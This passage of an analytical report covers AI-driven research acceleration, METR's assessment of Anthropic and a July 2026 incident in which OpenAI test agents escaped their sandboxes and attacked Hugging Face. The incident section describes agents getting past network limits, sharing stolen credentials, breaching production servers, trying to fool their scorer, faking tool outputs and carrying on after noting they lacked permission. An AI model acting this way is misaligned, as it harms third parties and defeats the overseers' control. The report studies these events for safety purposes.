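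The systems in these experiments mostly improved the code around a model, an approach that may yield less as models get better. Zhang, Hu and colleagues note that recent models need simpler surrounding code to do well on existing programming benchmarks. Their Polyglot results show that a better model can raise scores more than a long search for better code. If most of the possible improvement lies in training, an agent that cannot alter its training will soon run out of useful changes.

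Because of the same limit, these results are a poor guide to what would happen if agents could also change the training, as they might in AI research inside companies. Each trial would then cost far more than the few hundred dollars it takes to test an agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks. Another reason for caution is that weaker models could not run Hyperagents at all, and an approach that fails with one model may work with the next.

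The safety results probably carry over better, because they don't depend on the improvement being recursive or even large. They require only a process that selects changes for performance and ignores safety. Shao and colleagues also tested seven leading models of 2025 on 40 invented cases in which past success pointed towards the wrong action. In one, a medical agent's memory showed that reassuring people had worked well, and the agent told a gunshot victim to take deep breaths. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro each made this kind of mistake in more than 60% of cases, and none of the models made it without the memories. The researchers wrote the memories by hand, so the test measured how easily experience could mislead the models, not how often it would in practice. GPT-5 did best and Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst, although both were among the most capable models of the time.

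None of these experiments tested whether an agent would resist correction or try to escape. Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran their agents in isolated environments with time limits, recorded every change, and found no sign of malicious behaviour. Developers can check for the danger that the experiments did expose if they repeat the safety tests on each new version and keep those tests where the improver cannot edit them. Pu and colleagues found that studies of reusable improvers have focused on gains in ability and have seldom measured, in the same system, whether it remains safe and whether people can still intervene.

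## METR's 2026 assessment of AI-driven research at Anthropic

The agents in these experiments could rewrite their own code, but they could not change the training of the models they ran on. At AI companies, agents help with training under the direction of staff. Anthropic published several figures in 2026 on how much AI contributes to its research, and it invited METR to examine its internal data. METR concluded in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, probably in large part because of AI. Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic withheld most of the evidence METR found most informative.

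### What Anthropic had measured

In *When AI builds itself*, an essay Anthropic published in June, Favaro and Clark (2026) reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had between 2021 and 2025. They wrote that Claude could find its own method for solving a vaguely specified engineering problem, and could match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment. They wrote "We are not there yet" about Claude building its own successor, but thought this could happen sooner than most institutions were prepared for.

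The amount of code is easy to count but is a poor measure of research. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher writing in his own name, pointed out that engineers' other work limits how much code they can produce. If they used to spend half their time deciding what to write and checking the results, and each piece of code still needs as much of that work, even instant coding can only double their output. An eightfold rise therefore means either that the other work has also become faster or that engineers now do less of it for each piece of code. In the second case, much of the extra code may be worth little.

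In September, in a post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so any tendency of the models to overrate Claude's part would inflate the figure. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, extrapolated the company's data and got near-full automation by the end of 2027.

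If Claude finished its 26% of the work instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, research would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. The true gain could be larger, because researchers also use Claude to help with work they lead themselves, or smaller if they spend a lot of time checking Claude's work.

Anthropic also estimated the pace of progress in its system cards, which describe the abilities and risks of new models. It estimated a speed-up of 1.5 times or more in the card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, according to Mowshowitz, and 1.7 times in the card for Haiku 5.5, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling caused by AI as a threshold. In an August risk report, the company had said it did not believe its models had reached that threshold.

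METR (2026) had already criticized an earlier report in this series, Anthropic's February risk report. METR's May review covered the part on automated research, which relied on a staff survey. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's more important objection was that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before it could do all of it. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence about what the model could do.

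METR had learned from its own work how hard it is to measure AI's effect on productivity. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) recall an earlier METR study in which experienced programmers took 20% longer to finish tasks when they used the AI tools of early 2025. When METR tried to repeat the study with newer tools, more programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, which probably excluded many of the people it helped most. Some participants ran several agents at once, so METR could not reliably measure how long each task took.

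### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff assessed AI-driven research at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. Anthropic gave them data on each stage of training and the computing power it used, test scores for unreleased models, its own analyses of how much AI speeds up research, and forecasts for a future model. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), they also interviewed about 15 employees but did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or its unreleased models. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* explains that METR takes donations but no payment for such work, though AI companies let it use their models.

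Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before publication. METR could disclose that the company had done so, and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that had the greatest influence on METR's conclusions, saying it could help other AI developers go faster. METR acknowledges that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that the public must therefore rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal.

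The main evidence that METR could publish comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), which redraws METR's chart, puts the recent trend at about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year before October 2025.

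The evidence for a sustained acceleration in the scores depends heavily on three unreleased models, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them between July and October, according to The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Mowshowitz notes that without them, one could argue that the scores jumped once, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, and otherwise rose at the old rate.

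A single jump can look like an acceleration. Suppose the index normally rises 15 points a year, and a new kind of model adds 10 points once. The index gains 25 points that year, about 1.7 times the usual amount, then 15 again the next year. Only models that come after the jump can show whether the pace has changed. The unreleased models are evidence that it has, though three models over about four months make a short series. After redrawing the chart, dprkay agrees that a jump alone does not explain the data, but finds that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate fits quite well.

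| Estimate | Pace compared with earlier progress |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, system card for Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 times |
| Anthropic, system card for Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| METR, main estimate from Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, other ways of analysing the tests | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR, with other companies' models included | 1.4 times |
| dprkay, allowing for a jump at Mythos | 1.63 times |

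The lower figure for all companies has several possible explanations. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that much of Anthropic's faster progress came from catching up with its rivals, which can happen without any change in the leaders' pace. Anthropic may also have gained more from AI than its rivals did. Or the comparison may be uneven, if it included Anthropic's latest unreleased models but only other companies' public ones. The 1.9 describes only Anthropic, so it would be a mistake to apply it to the whole field.

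METR judged overall that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Most of the staff who worked on the assessment held this view, though they disagreed about the evidence. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, Mowshowitz writes, and METR's team had not expected a substantial one either.

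The judgement covers only well-specified tasks, because the index relies on tests with answers that are easy to check. This is a serious limitation because developers can train a model on such tasks by scoring millions of attempts automatically, so test scores might rise quickly without a similar gain in choosing a research question or interpreting a puzzling result. METR also notes that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace afterwards look fast. But some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and the index had sometimes understated how useful new models were in practice.

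Revenue is a rough check that does not depend on tests, but it can also mislead. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Over the period, OpenAI's revenue grew three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total rises, the combined growth rate rises too, even if neither company grows faster.

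### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic was using more of it, but the rate of increase had not risen enough to explain the change. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* points out that a burst of hiring, a new source of data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, and that other causes mattered more in late 2025.

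The 80% is a share of the acceleration, not of all the research. If the old pace is 1 and the new pace is 1.9, the acceleration is 0.9. On a simple reading, AI contributed 80% of that, or 0.72, and Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.18 times the old pace without it. METR could not publish most of its reasons for the 80%, which makes this the hardest of its main conclusions to check.

Some economists give more weight to spending. Naam reports that Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, and that it remains unclear how much of the gain came from AI. METR's finding about training compute does not settle this, because a company also needs computing power for experiments and for running its AI agents. The two explanations also overlap. If Anthropic buys more chips to run thousands of copies of Claude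 as research assistants, both AI and the spending speed up its progress.

The staff's estimates were far higher than METR's. In informal Slack polls, employees estimated that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae reports that METR treats these polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and one person's gain does not carry over to the whole company.

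Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report, thinks 12 may be about right. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she works backwards from the doubling. Suppose 60% of progress used to come from better methods and 40% from growth in training compute. If the total doubles while compute grows as before, the contribution of better methods must rise from 0.6 to 1.6, or about 2.7 times. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

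Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally and the computing power for experiments has not grown any faster. Labour then has to become four to nine times as productive, which is the square of the gain in methods. Because the easiest discoveries come first, she raises her estimate to about ten times. She compares this to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside.

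Her argument explains why a doubling of overall progress may require a much larger change in how people work. The figure depends heavily on the weight given to labour. If that weight is one third, as in the earlier example of research limited by computing power, the required gain is the cube instead of the square, or 8 to 27 times, even before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. Because the calculation can give results as far apart as 4 and 27, it does little to confirm the staff's figure of 12.

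Cotra also writes that, if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The published data do not establish that it compounds, because METR compared only the average rates in two periods. A one-time doubling of the rate could explain the difference, but compounding would require the rate to keep rising.

Taken at face value, the polls allow a rough test of this. At 29 points a year, Anthropic's index would rise by 7 to 10 points in the three or four months it took reported productivity to double. Productivity therefore rose by about 7% to 10% per index point, while Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the loop needs about 15% per point to sustain itself if r is 1. The numbers are too imprecise for a firm conclusion, but a twelvefold gain does not by itself imply a runaway process.

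METR was more worried about what might come next than this arithmetic suggests. It found no sign that limits on algorithms, data or computing power for training and experiments would stop progress in the following 12 months. But its view of these limits changed several times as it received more detailed information, so it had little confidence in that conclusion.

People still did the most important parts of the work. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI sped up research mainly as an assistant, and METR saw only some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said METR had found that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

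### Whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy describes the safeguards the company plans to have as its models become more capable. Cotra explains that its threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" has two parts. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that the cause is the automation of research rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs. According to 80,000 Hours, the company plans by that point to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development.

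On 2 November, in a filing for its planned sale of shares to the public, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" this definition. Cotra concludes from METR's report that the company already had. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the main assessment, METR says it thinks Anthropic's models of 15 July had plausibly crossed the threshold, although it agrees with the company that they posed little risk of catastrophe. According to KSL, METR also said that the public version of the August risk report understated the acceleration.

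Cotra's reading is reasonable, since the policy covers a pace that Anthropic merely expects and requires only that AI be a plausible cause, but other readings are possible. METR's main estimate is slightly below two, and its interval extends well to either side. METR also measured the acceleration against the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy refers to the fastest pace the company had sustained. If progress was faster than average for part of that period, a doubling may require a faster pace than METR's comparison suggests.

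McCandlish replied on the day the assessment appeared, in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, though it was hard to say exactly how much. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood relative to the threshold.

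His argument about a roadmap makes sense for a description of how Anthropic trains its models, but it is weaker for evidence of how fast they are improving, which a rival could not copy. Outsiders also cannot tell which redactions protect the public and which protect the company's business. Naam calls it irresponsible to withhold the evidence while announcing that such a threshold is near. Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196* that later in November OpenAI published figures showing how much better its models had become at predicting text during the first stage of training, and asked other companies to do the same. So a company can apparently release at least some data of this kind without giving away its methods.

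### OpenAI's "research intern" and Naam's objection

On 6 September, OpenAI had announced in a post called *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still directed the work and set the priorities. Help Net Security, a technology news site, reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human help. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

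OpenAI's claim is about which tasks its agents can do, while Anthropic's 26% is about who leads the work. Neither measures how fast the models improve. But OpenAI's post also charted how often its agents succeeded at real tasks of different lengths, month by month from January to July. Anthropic had not published this data. Google DeepMind then published a similar chart for a single period, and OpenAI extended its series in November.

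Naam uses these figures to argue that tests greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. On real work inside the companies, agents reached an 80% success rate only for tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on test scores were roughly six hours for Google, 41 times as long, and nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times as long.

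Part of this gap comes from measuring a task's length by the time a generally skilled programmer would need, as tests usually do. A specialist who knows the project might be up to ten times faster. Even with an adjustment for this, the tests overstate the length of real tasks by a factor of three or four. This matters for anyone who uses test scores to predict when AI will complete months of research alone.

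Naam's point about growth is more directly relevant to acceleration. Among the models METR has tested, the length of task they can complete with 80% success has doubled with each gain of about five points on Epoch's index. At 29 points a year, that length would double about every two months. Between June and October, the length of OpenAI's real tasks grew much more slowly than such extrapolations predict.

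Naam's figures are good evidence that progress on tests does not carry over fully to messier work, but they do not refute METR's estimate. They come from OpenAI and Google, not Anthropic. Researchers may also give better agents harder problems, which would keep success rates down even as the agents improved. And an agent that often fails can still save a lot of time if a researcher can quickly see which results are good. METR's assessment and Naam's figures could both be right if AI were making Anthropic's researchers much faster but were still a poor replacement for them.

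Independent testing may not settle the matter soon. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in a METR update from later in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that as public models get better at the skills that matter for AI research, those skills are getting harder to measure.

### Faster research under human control

METR based its main estimate on test scores, so the estimate is evidence about acceleration and not about control. Anthropic's staff still directed the research. METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, and it also thought they may have crossed the threshold for acceleration. These two views are consistent because the threshold is an early warning about pace.

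Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but wrote in a personal capacity, insists on this distinction in his Hyperdimensional essay *Iron Makes Iron*. He thinks letting AI control the development of its successors with little or no human oversight would be a bad idea, and he supports laws against it. But he considers this risk narrow, and worries that fear of it will lead governments to restrict any use of AI to improve AI, a longstanding practice.

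The line may be harder to maintain than Ball suggests, because people could keep the right to make every decision and still have little influence, like the judge in Conitzer's example. METR's published findings do not cover how carefully Anthropic's staff checked the work, so it is unclear how far this had already happened there.

Developing and testing a new safeguard might take three months. At twice the old pace, models improve as much in that time as they used to in six months. In September, while METR was still examining Anthropic's data, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress.

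The most direct evidence of a problem with oversight came from Anthropic. *Anthropic підійшов дуже близько до створення самозбудованого ШІ* (Сизов, 2026), an article on a Ukrainian news site, reports that the company warned in its November filing that its models might advance faster than its ability to develop and test safeguards. The company also said it had previously failed to detect a significant acceleration until after it had happened. No model had resisted control in that case, but the people monitoring the pace had noticed the change too late, and a plan to slow down when research speeds up depends on their noticing in time.

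## The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI did not connect them with the attack until a week after it ended. The two fullest accounts date from late August. One is a technical report by OpenAI. The other is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) wrote after six days at OpenAI's offices on behalf of METR. OpenAI chose the period they could examine and could remove non-public information, but they say they noted anything important that it removed.

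### What OpenAI was testing

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known security flaw. The agent has to use that flaw to reach a hidden piece of data, called a flag, and submit it as proof. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it switched off the safeguards that normally block such work. It ran the agents in closed environments called sandboxes. The agents had no direct internet access but could fetch software from an internal server.

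About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. OpenAI says it never intended to release the research model, but it had called the model "pre-release" in July, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

Many of the tasks were probably impossible, which nobody had intended. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken with the specified flaw. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident.

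### Warnings in May and June

In May, agents in training began leaving notes for each other on the software server, at first to ask for missing files. By 26 May some had used the server to reach the internet, and an internal team saw signs of this around then. On 26 June agents took administrator control of the server. A security alert the next day led staff to the ExploitGym test and the agents' message board, but the on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop the test.

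On 4 July heavy traffic from the agents knocked out the server. Staff then discovered the takeover, rebuilt the server, blocked the route the agents had used, and restarted the cybersecurity tests on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not yet know about the message board or understand what it meant that agents were communicating.

### The attack

On 8 July agents found a new way to reach the internet through the rebuilt server and set up new message boards. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 of them used the main board. By 13 July they had posted more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent became a coordinator and gave out hundreds of assignments.

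On 10 July an agent found valid Hugging Face login credentials on the public internet and posted them for the others. The next day agents entered the company's production systems, the machines that run its live services. About 700 agents took part in the attack, including more than 90% of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, copied four private collections of source code, and gained administrator rights over a group of machines. Dubach counts 17,613 actions by adding up the daily totals in Hugging Face's timeline.

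Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment. By then all eleven main coordinators had stopped too. Wijk and colleagues think something outside the agents ended their runs, but they don't know what. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

### Discovery and shutdown

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. The company had reported the intrusion to the police but did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected its own data.

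On 19 July agents gained control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. An alert that day prompted an investigation, which uncovered the attack on Hugging Face the next day, 20 July. OpenAI informed Hugging Face immediately and the public a day later.

OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym tests on 20 July and had reportedly shut down everything running on that family of research models by 23 July. Two days later it halted all training and use of the research model and models derived from it. It found one more version still running on 29 July.

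### Why the agents attacked

Investigators inferred the agents' motives from the reasoning the agents wrote out before acting. That reasoning may not reflect everything that drives a model's behaviour. OpenAI's report says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions, while Wijk and colleagues conclude that they were mainly trying to understand how the test scored them.

Within hours of setting up the main board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained each flag. They therefore looked for ways to fool the scorer, and thought Hugging Face might hold records or code showing how it worked.

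The investigators had an AI model sort the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
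| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The AI model classified the scorer as the main motive for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. Nobody checked this classification in detail, and the two motives are hard to separate because records of earlier attempts could help with either. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how agents got the flag, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they had already worked out, without attacking anyone.

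The incident supports part of Omohundro's argument about AI drives. The agents collected credentials, computers and administrator rights without being told to, because these might help with the task. The incident gives less support to the idea that they would protect themselves, since several agents ran experiments that risked ending their own runs so that others could learn from the results. One of them reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

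This doesn't refute the argument about self-preservation, because agents that believed they had already failed gave up very little. Russell's coffee-fetching robot also has more reason to avoid being switched off than an agent with hundreds of others working on the same problem.

The agents showed little sign of wanting power for its own sake. They often had no clear idea how the attack would help them, and after Hugging Face revoked their access, some reported this to the board or waited. They often tried to get past automated checks but seldom tried to deceive people, although a few gave malicious submissions harmless-looking labels. The investigation did not cover whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances.

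The agents knew the attack was unauthorized. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged the same limit but added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few showed restraint. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to private data. But in roughly 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found at most six agents that considered alerting a human and none that actually alerted one.

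### What failed and what held

OpenAI's instructions did not keep the agents to the task, and its sandboxes did not isolate them from the internet or from each other. Its monitoring produced alerts in June and early July, but staff misjudged how serious they were. OpenAI could still stop the agents once it understood what was happening. Hugging Face also detected the intrusion and ended it without knowing who was behind it.

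The loss of control was temporary, lasting about two days in Hugging Face's production systems and about twelve at OpenAI, counting from the agents' return to the internet on 8 July. People deserve only part of the credit for ending it, because nobody knows why so many agents stopped on 12 July.

It is less clear whether OpenAI's records stayed intact. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts in which agents faked a tool's output, always in small tests. OpenAI says no such attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless those logs differ from the transcripts OpenAI gave the investigators.

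Review fell behind in the investigation too. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol read them, although agents running on the same model had joined the attack. The model made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was studying without question. The agents' messages were strings of abbreviations that made little sense without context. This is close to what Kahn expected of agents trained to cooperate, though the messages were still recognisable as English.

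The attack did not involve recursive self-improvement, since the agents did not train a model or design a successor. The closest they came was building shared tools that made later agents more effective. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal OpenAI model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access, so a dangerous ability passed from one model to another without any training.

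OpenAI's ordinary training also made the behaviour more likely. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it, and earned a high score. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model. Training rewarded the agents for getting round obstacles, and would have done so even if AI had played no part in developing the model.

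### The case for human error

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, files the incident on his blog under "accidental cyberattacks" (Willison, 2026). Much evidence supports this reading. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises that OpenAI missed some signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI had also given persistent agents impossible tasks, turned off safeguards, and relied on a shared server that turned out to provide internet access. Other people's mistakes also contributed, as some Hugging Face users had exposed their credentials, and a customer of the cloud company Modal had left a service open to anyone, which the agents used as a base.

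OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario", caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistence and messages between agents. In its own tests, the instructions and software it uses in its products cut the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. It also says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. These results are preliminary, and nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed them. A hundredfold cut would reduce 700 attackers to seven. Seven might still have been enough, since a single agent found the credentials for all the others, but so few agents might never have built the shared tools.

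Human error explains how the agents could reach Hugging Face, but it does not explain as well why they carried on after recognising that they had no permission. In July, Fortune (2026) suggested that the models may not have considered their work cheating, but the reasoning that Wijk and colleagues later examined contradicts this. Unclear instructions do not explain much either, because the task explicitly limited agents to the specified flaw. A better excuse is that OpenAI had trained the agents to cooperate, so they may have treated requests from other agents as instructions.

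Ordinary security work could probably have prevented this attack, so the incident is weak evidence that control is impossible. But the argument about loss of control requires only that people make mistakes and that more capable agents find more of them.

### Other incidents and OpenAI's pauses

Similar cases elsewhere make the attack look less like an isolated event. The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens of incidents of misbehaviour across all the major AI companies. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. The earliest of these tests took place in April.

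OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August, but its agents broke out again in September. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run got past a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, and by 25 September it had also said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. The Associated Press linked this pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI's response was much more cautious than it had been in June.

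### How strong the research evidence is

Evidence about loss of control comes from studies as well as incidents. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, October 2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape control. Three members of the review team graded each study on whether it measured the property it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. Each grade was "reasonable", "caution" or "insufficient".

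The researchers labelled a finding "speculative" if any of its grades was "insufficient". Among the rest, they labelled findings with mostly "reasonable" grades "highly plausible" or "highly implausible", depending on the finding's direction, and the others "weakly" plausible or implausible. There were 25 findings in all because some studies covered several properties. The researchers also estimated how stricter or more lenient graders would have changed the results.

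| Property | Findings for / against | Verdict | Stricter grading | More lenient grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (acting and planning independently) | 3 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
| Copying itself without help | 1 / 1 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Learning a goal that fits only the training | 1 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
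| Persuasion | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness (knowing its own circumstances) | 3 / 3 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception | 6 / 1 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

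Uuk and colleagues call loss of control as a whole "weakly plausible", meaning that some evidence points towards it but has serious flaws. They give no estimate of how likely it is. They did not calculate the overall verdict from the eight properties, because nobody has a tested model of how the properties combine. They placed only one finding in either of the "highly" categories, and it counted against situational awareness. They graded no study "reasonable" on whether its results would hold outside the laboratory.

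The review's conclusion depends on which studies the researchers chose. They favoured influential ones, which tend to report striking results, so the evidence may be even weaker than it looks. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI, but the review does little to support the campaigners' case. The review also leaves out the possibility that people lose control gradually by handing over decisions they can no longer check.

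The review's search for studies ended in August 2025, so it does not count the Hugging Face attack. The attack provides some of the evidence the review found missing, because it affected real systems and nobody staged it. It strengthens the case on reward hacking most and adds little on self-preservation. It also casts doubt on the verdict against situational awareness, since the agents knew they were taking a test and reasoned at length, though incorrectly, about how it was scored. Uuk and colleagues warn that researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous properties realistically without taking unacceptable risks, in which case much of the best evidence would have to come from accidents.

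## Warnings and dissent since 2017

Public warnings about self-improving AI began years before incidents like the Hugging Face break-in supported them. The first warnings came mostly from researchers and campaigners. By 2026, people who ran the leading AI companies were asking governments for the means to slow their industry.

### Principles and a quarrel in 2017

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute invited researchers, executives and philosophers to a meeting at Asilomar in California. The participants adopted 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of them. Under one principle, AI systems designed to improve or copy themselves in ways that could rapidly raise their quality or number "must be subject to strict safety and control measures". People could support this without expecting anyone to build such a system, and the principle did not specify the measures or who would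 impose them.

Conitzer remembers three groups at Asilomar: people from technology companies, academics like himself, and futurists. A woman sat down beside him and first asked when he thought the intelligence explosion would happen. He explains that academics avoided that kind of question because earlier researchers had damaged the field's reputation by promising too much.

Musk and Zuckerberg quarrelled over AI in July 2017, though neither explained how the danger would or wouldn't arise. Musk told a meeting of American state governors that AI threatened the existence of human civilisation and that they should regulate it before something went wrong. Zuckerberg, in a Facebook broadcast, called such doomsday talk "pretty irresponsible" and pointed to safer cars and better medical diagnosis. Musk replied that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was limited. Chollet's essay in November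 set out a technical argument for the sceptics' side.

### From a pause to a prohibition

In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter. Its signatories included Bengio, Russell and Musk, and Musk had set up a new AI company that same month. The signatories feared a race to build systems that nobody could reliably control, but they did not mention self-improvement. They asked all developers to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months and to use the time to agree on safety rules, but no major developer paused.

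Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, sought wider agreement with a one-sentence statement. It said that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal ...". Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, signed it, as did Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement was easy to sign because it asked for no particular policy and did not explain how AI might kill everyone, so even someone worried only about terrorists using AI to design a virus could have signed it.

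In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues warned of an irreversible loss of human control and asked companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. AI that speeds up AI research was a minor part of their argument.

Self-improving AI is central to *AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. A fictional company automates programming early in 2027 and then most of its research, until its agents make a year's progress in a week. One system secretly plans to make its successor loyal to itself. In one ending the company continues and AI kills nearly everyone in 2030, while in the other the company slows down and people keep control. The scenario shows how acceleration and misalignment could combine. It is not evidence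 that either will happen, though Kokotajlo and his co-authors also published forecasts to support their dates.

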